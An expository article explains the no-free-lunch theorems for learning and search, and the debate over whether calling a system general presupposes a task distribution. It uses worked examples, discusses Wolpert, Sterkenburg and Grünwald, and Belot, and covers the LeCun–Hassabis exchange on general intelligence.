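# No-free-lunch theorems and whether generality depends on a chosen task distribution

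## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about learning from data and about search. The best known shows that, averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally, every method performs the same and none does better than chance. The theorems date from the 1990s and come from machine learning and optimization (the study of how to find the best option among many), but people now also cite them in arguments over the word "general". If all methods perform the same across all problems, then a system that people call general must owe its reputation to the particular problems they tried it on. Some writers conclude that the word means nothing until somebody specifies which problems count and how much each one counts. Whether that follows depends on the exact statements of the theorems, which are narrower than the phrase "no free lunch" suggests.

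David Hume raised the worry behind the theorems in 1739–40, when he argued that even after we have often seen two things go together, we have no reason to infer anything about cases beyond our experience. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces a line from Hume through the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that learning without bias is futile, to the first formal results. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, built on a preprint by David Wolpert to prove that good performance in some learning situations must come with an equal degree of bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many problems that favour the first as the second. Wolpert and Macready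 (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, then extended the result to search. That paper had over 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020, according to Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

### Three mornings of oatmeal

A learner here is a rule that takes data and returns predictions for cases it has not seen. A task is a problem together with a way of scoring the result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorem with tasks small enough to write out in full.

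Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and predicts, before tasting it, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the verdicts from earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. Each history is one task, and a learner's score on it is its error, the share of the three predictions that are wrong. A learner is a rule that gives a prediction for each possible past. There are seven pasts: no data on the first morning, T or N on the second, and TT, TN, NT or NN on the third. With two possible predictions for each, there are 2⁷ = 128 learners.

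The table gives the errors of three of the 128. One always predicts T. The other two predict T on the first morning, and afterwards one repeats the previous day's verdict and the other reverses it.

| History | Always T | Repeat yesterday | Reverse yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| TTN | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| TNT | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| TNN | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| NTT | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
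| NTN | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| NNT | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NNN | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each column contains one 0, three entries of 1/3, three of 2/3 and one 1, in a different order. Each column's average is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 4/8 = 1/2, and the same holds for the other 125 learners.

This is because, for any given learner, each pattern of hits and misses over the three mornings, such as hit, miss, hit, comes from exactly one history. The learner's first prediction is known, so whether it hits or misses determines the first verdict. That verdict determines the second prediction, whose success or failure determines the second verdict, and so on. The eight histories therefore match the eight patterns one to one, and every learner has no misses on one history, one miss on three, two on three and three on one. A learner can also hedge by announcing a probability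 instead of a verdict. If its error on a morning is the probability it gave to the wrong outcome, a cautious learner has very low and very high errors on fewer histories, but its average error is still 1/2, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note.

On the third morning, the data consist of two verdicts, and either possible third verdict is consistent with them. The data therefore give no reason to prefer repeating yesterday's verdict to reversing it, although repeating looks like learning from experience and reversing looks perverse. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some predictions over others that fit the data equally well. All 128 learners have one, including the learner that ignores the data and always predicts T.

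### The counting proof

Machine learning more often deals with classification, which means assigning the right label to each kind of object. In a second version of the example, Sterkenburg and Grünwald let the eater check each bowl's temperature, colour and smell before tasting. Each feature has two values, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign one of two tastes to each kind. A learner sees the labels of six kinds and must label the other two. Four of the 256 possibilities agree with those six labels, one for each way of labelling the remaining pair. Whatever the learner answers, it labels both unseen kinds correctly under one of these four possibilities, one correctly under two, and neither correctly under the last. Its average error on the unseen kinds is again 1/2.

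That figure is the off-training-set error, the error rate counted only on cases absent from the training data, and the result depends on counting this way. If we score the learner on all eight kinds instead, a learner that repeats the six labels it has seen averages an error of 1/8 over the labelings, because it can go wrong only on the remaining two. A learner that contradicts all six averages 7/8. Memorizing the training labels therefore lowers the average error under this ordinary measure, which most of learning theory uses. Wolpert considers off-training-set error the more natural measure of generalization. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that it is clearly better when labels are noisy, since the learner then still has something to estimate even about cases it has already seen.

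*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a short general proof by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the training data fix the labels of m inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs can still have any of the k labels, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Choosing a label for one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions assign that label to that input, whichever label is chosen. Any prediction for the unseen input is therefore correct for exactly one in k of the functions that fit the data, however the learner arrived at it.

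The worked example has 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered 0 to 18. In the data, inputs 4, 8 and 11 have labels 4, 8 and 11 respectively. Nearly everyone would guess that input 0 has label 0. But 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and for each of the 19 labels, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions assign that label to input 0. One of the functions that assign it label 9 is a fairly simple cubic polynomial (with arithmetic modulo 19). The preference for "the label equals the input" is an inductive bias that does not come from the three observations.

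Adding a prior, a distribution over possible problems assumed before seeing any data, turns the counting into a statement about probability. A uniform prior gives every function the same probability. In the example, someone who starts from a uniform prior and updates correctly on the three observations still gives each possible label of input 0 a probability of 1/19. The observations eliminate a vast number of functions, but they eliminate the same number for each possible label.

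This is also the main reason to doubt that the theorem matters much. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), Rao and colleagues accepted Schaffer's law but argued that his way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. In such a universe the label of each unseen case is a fresh coin toss, and the law reduces to the observation that nobody can predict coin tosses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that the uniform prior is a worst-case assumption for learning, and that it amounts to assuming at the outset that nothing can be learned from examples. The theorem is still true, but it has no direct bearing on a world where some problems are likelier than others. Counting functions cannot settle whether ours is such a world (whether its data have short descriptions, for example).

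The original results by Schaffer and Wolpert also cover tasks in which the label depends partly on chance. A task is then a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, and "uniform" means uniform over those distributions. With two labels and the usual score of 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, every learner's expected off-training-set error is again 1/2. The theorem can fail with other ways of scoring errors.

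A notorious consequence of the theorem concerns cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data, checking which of several learners does best on that part, and using that learner. Anti-cross-validation uses the learner that does worst. Each procedure as a whole is a rule from data to predictions, so the theorem applies to both. Wolpert concluded in a 1996 paper that anti-cross-validation has the lower expected error on as many targets as cross-validation does.

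### Search, and the exact condition

In a search problem, a method picks a point, observes its value, and uses what it has seen so far to choose the next point. It tries to reach a good value quickly and doesn't have to predict anything. Drug design can be treated as a search through mixtures of chemicals in which each trial is expensive. Wolpert and Macready assumed a finite number of points and possible values. They counted only evaluations of new points, so a method neither gains nor loses by returning to a point it has already tried.

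Their theorem applies to any two search methods, any number of evaluations, and any performance measure that depends only on the values observed so far. The number of functions on which the first method attains a given level of performance equals the number on which the second attains it. Averaged uniformly over all functions, a method that always climbs towards higher values therefore finds the maximum no sooner than one that always descends. The restriction to observed values excludes some things that practitioners care about, such as wall-clock time.

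The reason is the one-to-one matching from the oatmeal example. Suppose there are three points, each with the value 0 or 1, and a fixed search method visits all three. From the sequence of values it observes, we can work out which point it visited first, then second, and so recover the whole function. The eight possible functions therefore produce eight different sequences, so across all eight functions each method produces every sequence exactly once. Two methods can differ only in which function produces which sequence, and that difference doesn't affect a uniform average over the functions.

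Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, on such an average, every search method needs the same expected number of evaluations to find its first optimal point. If n of s points are optimal, that number is (s + 1)/(n + 1). With a prize behind one of three doors, it is 4/2 = 2.

The same paper contains the sharpest form of the search theorem. A uniform prior is sufficient for the tie between methods, but it is not necessary, and Igel and Toussaint found the condition that is both. The prior must give equal probability to any two functions that take the same values equally often. In the case of three points with values 0 or 1, the eight functions fall into four groups according to how many points have the value 1:

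| Points with value 1 | Functions (values at points 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|
| none | 000 |
| one | 100, 010, 001 |
| two | 110, 101, 011 |
| three | 111 |

The groups can have any probabilities, as long as the functions within each group are equally likely. For example, if exactly one door hides a prize and all doors are equally likely, the prior is far from uniform over the eight functions, but every order of opening the doors still takes two tries on average. But the order matters if the prize is behind door 1 with probability 1/2 and behind each of the others with probability 1/4. Opening door 1 first then takes 1.75 tries on average, and opening it last takes 2.25.

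Igel and Toussaint generalize this to prove that no weaker condition is sufficient. Take two functions from the same group with unequal probabilities. They take the same values equally often, so one is a reshuffling of the other. We can therefore choose two search methods, each visiting the points in a fixed order, so that the first method produces the same sequence of values on the first function as the second method does on the second function. Let the performance measure award 1 for that sequence and 0 for any other. Each method's expected score is then the probability of its corresponding function, so the two scores differ.

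A similar condition applies when we restrict attention to a set of functions and treat its members as equally likely. All methods tie over such a set if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that if a function is in the set, so is every function made by shuffling its values among the points. In the example, a closed set must contain all or none of each of the four groups. This allows 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets out of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of the eight functions, or one in 17.

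This example is very small, and the share falls fast in larger ones. With s points and v values, there are as many groups as there are ways to choose s items from s + v − 1, as Igel and Toussaint prove in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. Four points and two values give 31 closed sets out of 65,535, while eight points and two values give 511 out of roughly 10⁷⁷. Similarly, the priors that satisfy the condition occupy zero volume in the space of priors. For three points and two values, a prior has seven numbers that can vary freely, but a prior that meets the condition has only three.

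Such counts show how restrictive the condition is, but they are poor evidence about how often real problems meet it, because they treat every set of functions as equally likely. The original theorem looked irrelevant because it made the same kind of assumption. Igel and Toussaint recognized this problem and considered what would follow if the few closed sets were the ones that matter. They argued that in most real problems some points are neighbours and others are not, and that people have reason to expect a limit on how sharply the value changes between neighbours. If that limit excludes the steepest possible jumps, the set of functions it defines is not closed, because shuffling the values can put the highest and lowest next to each other. This is a better argument than the count, though it still relies on a belief about which problems arise.

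When the condition fails, the only guarantee is that some method beats some other method on some performance measure, which Igel and Toussaint call a free appetizer rather than a free lunch. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, add that the condition is exact only if one cares about every performance measure. On a single measure, such as the highest value among the first few evaluations, methods can tie even over sets that are not closed.

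Knowing that the prior is non-uniform also does not show which method to choose. Wolpert's 2020 chapter includes a theorem that search methods still tie if one averages their performance uniformly over all possible priors instead of over all possible problems. A method that does better than another under some priors therefore does correspondingly worse under the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer a similar argument from Wolpert's 1996 paper by objecting that equal weights on priors need a justification, just as equal weights on problems did.

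### Failure without averaging

A worst-case version of the theorem does not rely on a uniform average or any other assumption about how likely each task is. For every learner, there is a task on which it fails although another learner succeeds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive this from the averaging version. If a learner's off-training-set error averages 1/2 over all tasks, then its error is 1/2 or more on at least one task. On a noise-free form of that task, a learner that ignores its data and always outputs the task's correct labels has zero error.

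The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, gives a variant that uses the ordinary error over all inputs, seen and unseen. The training sample covers at most half of the possible inputs, and the average error on the unseen ones is 1/2. On some task, the learner's expected error over all inputs is therefore at least 1/4, while another learner's is zero. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalized the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, which verifies each logical step.

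The rival learner in these proofs succeeds because the answers are built into it, and it would do badly on almost any other task. The theorem therefore establishes that an inductive bias has a drawback, not that the rival learns better in the ordinary sense. A fixed rule from data to predictions favours some tasks and does badly on others, including some that a different rule could have handled. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this to be the sound core of the whole family of results, but they limit it to rules whose only input is data. Many standard methods also require the user to supply a model, which in effect states the bias to use this time, and one can fairly expect such a method only to do as well as possible given that model.

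The averaging theorems do not apply in some settings. Shuffling the values of a continuous function generally destroys its continuity, so the argument from closed sets does not carry over directly, and *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) credits Maurice Clerc with a proof that the theorem fails for certain classes of continuous functions. Papers on continuous problems disagree. Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud titled a 2010 paper *Continuous lunches are free*, while a later paper is titled *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014). Everitt and colleagues observe that the outcome depends on how one generalizes the finite theorem. Wolpert lists free lunches in coevolution, where candidate solutions earn their scores by competing with one another. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that the theorem also does not cover search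 methods that revisit points, if one counts the repeats.

### Two claims and a score

People often cite the theorems to support the claim that no single model can be best at everything. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) objects that Wolpert instead proved something closer to "you can't learn from data without making assumptions". People confuse the claim that all learners perform equally well when averaged uniformly over tasks with the claim that no learner is best on every task.

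The claim that no learner is best assumes much less than the claim that all learners are equal. It needs no average and no prior, only a pair of tasks that demand opposite answers from the same data. It follows from the equality claim in the finite settings above but does not imply it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on computable learners that predict endless sequences of 0s and 1s. For every learner in Belot's settings, another performs well in all the same situations and in some others, so no learner is best and they are not all equal.

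Two learners with the same average error can also differ greatly in how often, and by how much, each beats the other. In the oatmeal table, "always T" has the lower error on three histories (TNT, NTT and NTN), each time by 1/3. "Repeat yesterday" has the lower error on only two, by 1/3 on TNN and by 2/3 on NNN. The margins add up to 1 for each learner, as the theorem requires. Wolpert and Macready call such differences head-to-head distinctions.

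If the tasks are restricted, learners no longer all have the same average performance. For example, if oats that go off stay off, only four histories remain possible: TTT, TTN, TNN and NNN. "Repeat yesterday" does at least as well as "always T" on all four and strictly better on two, so it dominates "always T". Over all eight histories, no learner can dominate another, because the dominant one would have a better average.

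A formula makes such comparisons explicit. A task distribution is a set of tasks with a weight on each, the weights summing to one. The generality score of a system is its average performance over a stated task distribution:

G(system) = Σ weight(task) × performance(system, task), where the sum runs over all tasks in the set.

*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) notes that the weights in the non-uniform version of the search theorem can represent how often each task comes up or how much somebody cares about it. Wolpert similarly writes expected performance as an inner product of two vectors, one describing the algorithm and one describing the world, so a method does well to the extent that the two vectors align.

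If performance is one minus the error and all eight histories have equal weight, every oatmeal learner scores 1/2. If the four histories in which spoiled oats stay spoiled each have weight 1/4, "repeat yesterday" scores 3/4, "always T" 1/2 and "reverse yesterday" 5/12. If the two alternating histories, TNT and NTN, each have weight 1/2, "reverse yesterday" scores highest, at 5/6, and "repeat yesterday" scores 1/6. For search methods, Igel and Toussaint's condition specifies exactly which weights produce a tie on every performance measure. Under any other weights, some methods score higher than others on at least one measure, and the formula does not determine which weights to use.

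## The view that every claim of generality presupposes a task distribution

The formula for a generality score requires task weights but doesn't specify them. Some people conclude that anyone who calls a system general, or more general than another, has also assumed a task distribution, whether or not they state it. The best case for this view draws on David Wolpert's theorems about search and learning. Applying them to the word "general" takes only a short further step, because the central formula in his argument has the same form as the generality score.

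### The inner-product formula

Wolpert considers a fixed search method, a fixed number of evaluations and some way of scoring the values it finds. The person running the search usually doesn't know which function f they are searching, so P(f) stands for the probability that it is f. The probability that the method reaches a given level of performance is then

Σ D(f) × P(f), where the sum runs over all functions f

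and D(f) is the probability that the method reaches that level on f. D and P are both vectors, meaning lists with one number for each function, and this way of multiplying two vectors is their inner product. D describes only the method and P only the world, and the method does well when the two align.

Average performance works the same way. Suppose again that a prize is behind one of three doors, and that Anna and Ben have different views about where it is likely to be:

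| Prize behind | Tries if opened in order 1, 2, 3 | Tries if opened in order 3, 2, 1 | Anna's P | Ben's P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Door 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Door 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

With Anna's P, as before, the first order takes 1.75 tries on average and the second takes 2.25. With Ben's P, the figures are reversed. Anna and Ben therefore rank the two orders differently, though both calculated correctly.

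Whether one of them is mistaken about something else depends on what P stands for. They can both be right if they play in different game shows, or if P records how much each of them cares about each case, but at most one of them is right if they are estimating the habits of the same host. Disputes about generality can be of either kind. Two people may disagree about how often a system will face legal questions, which is a factual question, or about how much legal questions should count, which knowing how often they come up would not settle.

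Researchers rarely write P(f) down. According to Wolpert, they usually specify it implicitly by restricting attention to a class of problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. He supposes that the many thousands of person-years spent on this problem have produced methods aligned with the instances that interest researchers. Wolpert and Macready add that someone who uses the same method on every instance acts as if they knew only the instance's class, even when they know all the distances between the cities.

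A similar formula holds for learning if the score treats the guess and the truth symmetrically. One vector describes what the learner guesses from the training data, and the other gives the probability of each possible target function given those data. How well the learner generalizes depends on how well the two vectors align.

On this account, people call a system general when its strengths match the problems they have in mind. For this reason, Wolpert and Macready warned in 1997 that results on a few sample problems are of limited use and that people should be very wary of extending them to other problems.

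### Searching downhill and uphill

Wolpert's first illustration compares two methods of searching for a low value. A hill-descending method moves from its current point to the lowest neighbour, while a hill-ascending method moves to the highest. The search theorem implies that the two perform equally well on average over all functions, even though the hill-ascending method seems sure to fail.

An example with four points in a row shows why. Suppose the points have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, which allows 24 functions. Both methods begin by evaluating the two middle points. The descending method then evaluates the end next to the lower of the two, and the ascending method evaluates the other end. If the values from left to right are 1, 2, 3, 4, the descending method finds the 1 and the ascending method finds the 4. Swapping the end values gives 4, 2, 3, 1 and leaves the middle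 values unchanged, so both methods make the same moves, but now the descending method finds the 4 and the ascending method finds the 1. Every function can be paired with another in this way, so each method beats the other on 12 of the 24, and by the same margins.

The descending method wins when the slope in the middle continues to the ends. Most people expect real problems to be like that, and Wolpert doesn't say they are wrong. He argues that this expectation is a P(f) that gives more weight to 12 of the functions than to the other 12. Without an argument for that expectation, nobody has a formal justification for going downhill. Preferring any method to one that picks points at random requires the same kind of argument.

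### Cross-validation and its opposite

The second illustration compares cross-validation, which chooses the learner that does best on held-back data, with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the one that does worst. This comparison is more disturbing than the first because cross-validation does not seem to assume anything about the shape of the function.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, considers a choice between two learners that predict a label of 0 or 1. The majority learner predicts, for every unseen input, whichever label was more common in the training data. The anti-majority learner predicts the less common one. Suppose the target function gives every input the same label, with 0 and 1 equally likely to be that label. Cross-validation then chooses the majority learner and makes no errors on unseen inputs, while anti-cross-validation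 chooses the anti-majority learner and is always wrong.

Anti-cross-validation's error rate of 1 under this prior must be offset by an error rate below 1/2 under some other prior. The two learners always make opposite predictions, so their error rates add up to 1 (ties aside), and cross-validation must do worse than chance under that other prior. This happens, for example, when the training data always come from the first three inputs, and those inputs share one label while all the rest have the other. Because the three training labels are identical, cross-validation chooses the majority learner and gets every unseen input wrong, while anti-cross-validation gets them all right.

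This rules out the claim that cross-validation succeeds whenever any method does. Wolpert thinks this matters because he sees cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, in which scientists choose between theories by testing them on new experiments. Scientists argue about most other biases, such as a preference for smooth functions or simple hypotheses, but he observes that nobody disputes the one behind cross-validation, although it is very hard to say mathematically which P(f) it corresponds to.

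The argument also applies to track records. In Wolpert's 2020 chapter, two professors, Smith and Jones, each produce a search method for every function they receive, and Smith's methods have usually done better. One rule predicts that Smith will stay ahead, and another predicts that Jones will do better from now on. Each rule beats the other in the same number of possible universes. Someone who calls a system general because it has outperformed others on many past tasks uses the first rule, and so assumes something about how the untested tasks relate to the tested ones.

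Wolpert speculated in 2020 that head-to-head distinctions between methods with equal average performance might justify cross-validation, but in the 2021 paper he held that such distinctions give no reason to prefer one method to another in the most conventional forms of Bayesian decision theory. He does think that learners differ in some respects, and in 1996 he followed his best-known paper on learning with a companion, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*.

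### Averaging over priors

Both illustrations assume a uniformly random world, and the real world is not uniformly random. Wolpert thinks that this fact alone does not help anyone choose a method, because the choice depends on how the distribution differs from uniform. If Anna learns that the host favours one door but not which one, she still has no reason to open door 1 first.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 2005 paper by Giraud-Carrier and Provost that separates two assumptions. The "weak assumption of machine learning" is that the problems we face come from a non-uniform distribution. The strong assumption is that we know this distribution, explicitly or implicitly, to a useful approximation. Wolpert accepts the weak assumption, and wrote in 1996 that non-uniformity is why some algorithms tend to do better than others in practice. But only the strong assumption favours a particular method.

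He supports his answer with his theorem about averaging over priors. If there are finitely many functions, a prior is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The set of all such lists has a geometric shape, which for three doors is a triangle whose corners are the priors that are certain of one door. The proof has three steps:

1. Average all the priors, giving equal weight to equal regions of the shape. The shape is symmetric between functions, so every function has the same average probability.
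2. A method's expected performance under a prior is an inner product. Averaging it over all priors therefore gives the same result as taking the inner product with the averaged prior.
3. The averaged prior is uniform, and under a uniform prior all methods tie.

For the doors, every order of opening takes two tries when averaged over the whole triangle.

The proof also shows that the theorem adds little, because an equal mixture of all priors is the uniform prior. Anyone with a reason to reject the uniform prior has the same reason to reject the mixture.

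### The burden of proof

In the 1996 paper, Wolpert used a similar result to argue that uniform distributions are the average case and not a pathological one. He also put the burden on anyone using a learner to show that the true prior favours that learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that his critics accepted this burden too easily. The critics replied that the world has strong regularities, which Wolpert had never denied, and then had to justify a particular non-uniform distribution with no obvious way to do so. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view, the critics should instead have asked Wolpert to justify the uniform distribution.

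The uniform prior is a strong assumption, since it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's observation that the uniform distribution over endless sequences of 0s and 1s gives probability 1 to those that contain 1s half the time in the long run and that no computer program could generate. Someone who adopts this distribution to avoid making assumptions is therefore certain in advance that the sequence has no computable pattern.

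Sterkenburg and Grünwald also ask what it means to assign a probability to a possible learning situation. If the probability is a degree of belief, philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the idea that a uniform prior is the objectively correct way to express ignorance. Wolpert seems to treat P(f) as a physical fact instead, since he suggested in 1996 that someone with enough knowledge of physics and human psychology could calculate the distribution exactly. In that case, Anna and Ben could not both be right about the same host. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to believe that an objective distribution generates learning situations, let alone a uniform one.

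They conclude that the claim "all learners are equivalent" lacks support, and they keep only the worst-case result that there is no universal data-only learner. Even this result depends on which situations are possible. It is false if we build the uniform prior into the problem, so that the only possible world is one with random labels, because every learner does equally well there and so counts as universal.

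In a reply to Schurz, Wolpert answers the charge that he assumes a uniform prior. He calls it a "category error" to read the theorems as resting on assumptions about what we should believe. He argues that the uniform average is a mathematical tool for comparing learners, and he does not endorse it as a description of the world or of our ignorance. In his view, the theorems mainly show that if one learner does better than another under some priors, it does worse under others.

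This answer fits the mathematics. For any set of functions, a method's total performance on that set equals a constant minus its total on all other functions, and the constant is the same for every method. The equation holds whatever anyone believes about which functions are likely, so any argument for preferring one method must assume something about the problems. But equal totals make methods equally good only if every function counts equally, so Wolpert cannot show that all learners are equivalent if the uniform prior is only a tool.

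The end of Wolpert's reply to Schurz fits less well with this answer. Schurz prefers a prior that is uniform over how often 1s occur in a sequence, not over the possible sequences. Wolpert objects that statistical physics relies on a uniform distribution over patterns, such as the joint states of the tiny magnets in a simple model of a magnet, and that thousands of experiments support it. He speaks of "strong arguments in favor of a uniform prior". But these arguments are empirical and concern particular physical systems, so they do not show that a uniform prior is right for all the problems a learner might face.

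### Results that need no prior

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) avoids the dispute by proving results that need no probability distribution over problems. In his simplest setting, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and predicts each bit before it appears. The learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are correct.

Every learner fails far more often than it succeeds, in the sense that an infinite list can contain all the sequences on which it succeeds but not all those on which it fails. After any finite beginning, the learner's own predictions determine one way for the sequence to continue, and every sequence on which it succeeds must be one of these continuations. The finite beginnings can all be listed, so the sequences on which it succeeds can be too. Every learner also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which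 reverses each of its predictions and never succeeds on the same sequence.

Some learners are nevertheless strictly better than others. A learner that always predicts 1 succeeds on every sequence that eventually contains only 1s, but fails on the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A second learner starts by predicting 1 and, after each mistake, switches between predicting 1 and predicting the alternating sequence. Once a sequence has settled into all 1s, this learner makes at most one more mistake. On the alternating sequence, it makes only one mistake. It therefore succeeds wherever the first learner does and on at least one more sequence.

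Belot proves that we can extend any learner in this way to cover any further list of sequences. Every learner leaves out more sequences than a list can contain, so for any learner there is a better one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for this reason in 1963 that there cannot be a cleverest learning machine. The result also holds if the learner must be computable, as long as a single program can generate all the added sequences.

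This result is compatible with the oatmeal example, where no learner could dominate another over all eight histories, because the two cases are scored differently. The second learner succeeds on more sequences than the first, but it can take longer to settle on a sequence of 1s and so make more mistakes. Belot's criterion ignores any finite number of mistakes. If we stopped the sequence after three bits and counted errors, the two learners would tie on average again. Whether a better learner exists can therefore depend on how we score the tasks, even when the tasks include every possible sequence.

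The improvement would not change a uniform average. If each bit is a fair coin toss, the chance that a sequence comes from any given list is zero, so every learner in Belot's simplest setting has a success rate of zero. The learner that always predicts 1 and the learner that improves on it are therefore equal on average, although the second succeeds on every sequence the first does and on others as well. Belot points out that an inductive learner and its evil twin also have success sets with the same mathematical structure, so without further assumptions there is parity between them. But the same is true of a learner and its improved version, so this kind of parity is no evidence that two learners are equally general.

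Belot also considers a more lenient criterion, which lets a learner make mistakes forever as long as their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. The sequences on which the learner succeeds are then too numerous to list, but they are still rare in a topological sense. Imagine a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence, each adding as many bits as they like. For any learner, the second player can force a sequence on which it fails. Belot proves similar results for learners that forecast probabilities. He acknowledges that most of his results depend on a choice of topology, roughly a convention about which sequences or distributions count as close to one another. The usual choice is natural for sequences but is only one of several natural choices for probability distributions. His constructions of the evil twin and the improved learner in the simplest setting do not depend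 on this choice.

Restricting the possibilities can allow a learner to succeed in every remaining case. Belot explains in *Mechanical Turkeys* that if we can list the possible sequences, a learner can predict the next bit using the first sequence on the list that agrees with the data. The learner will eventually be right whichever sequence on the list is the true one. This ignores the computation required, and Belot shows that such strategies become severely limiting once we take it into account.

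### No best learner, or no differences in generality?

The theorems support the claim that no learner is best everywhere, but not the claim that all learners are equally general. Belot's results extend the first claim to infinite sequences. In the finite case, the second claim depends on weighting the tasks uniformly or in one of the other special ways that make all learners tie, and nobody has shown that those weights are right. In Belot's setting, the second claim is false under an ordinary meaning of "more general", since one learner can succeed wherever another does and in further cases.

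The view that every claim of generality presupposes a task distribution falls between these two claims. It is right when each system outperforms the other on some tasks. If one system is better at chess and another at translation, shifting weight from one task to the other can reverse their ranking, so which one counts as more general overall depends on the weights.

This view does not hold when one system dominates another. If a system does at least as well on every task in a set and better on at least one, its average is at least as high under every weighting, and strictly higher whenever a task on which it does better has positive weight. Calling it the more general of the two over that set requires a list of tasks and a way of scoring them, but no distribution. Whether one system dominates still depends on which tasks are on the list. When spoiled oats stay spoiled, "repeat yesterday"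 dominates "always T" over the four possible histories. If we add the single history TNT, "always T" makes fewer errors on it, so neither rule dominates and the ranking depends on the weights again.

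## The view that general intelligence does not mean universal intelligence

In a public exchange in December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that the word "general" does not fit any intelligence, human or artificial. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. If Hassabis is right, the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a system that is best at everything but not one that is general in a weaker sense.

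### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun made his remarks on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which he thinks humans are bad at because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. As quoted in Fast Company (2025), he explained the illusion by saying that humans are general over all the problems they can imagine, but that there are many they cannot imagine. He added that there are "lots of mathematical arguments for this".

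Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree around the distribution it is learning. He did not claim that anyone has universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, meaning all those that a computer program could simulate.

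Hassabis described brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any program. He held that such an architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He granted that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but found it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

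Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about current AI. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), and LeCun also doubted that large language models would lead to it. Both also think that finite systems must specialise, but they disagree about whether a specialised system can still count as general.

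### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The paper rejects both as circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then cite humans as the model of it. It argues that evolution made humans good at adapting to tasks that mattered for survival and left them unable to do many others well.

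Goldfeder and colleagues also require any goal for AI research to be feasible, consistent and measurable. They reject definitions of AGI that cover every computable task as infeasible. They reject those that cover only human tasks, or only economically valuable ones, as inconsistent, because a system that meets them is not truly general. This second objection assumes that "general" means "universal", which Hassabis denies. A hospital can be called general without treating every conceivable illness.

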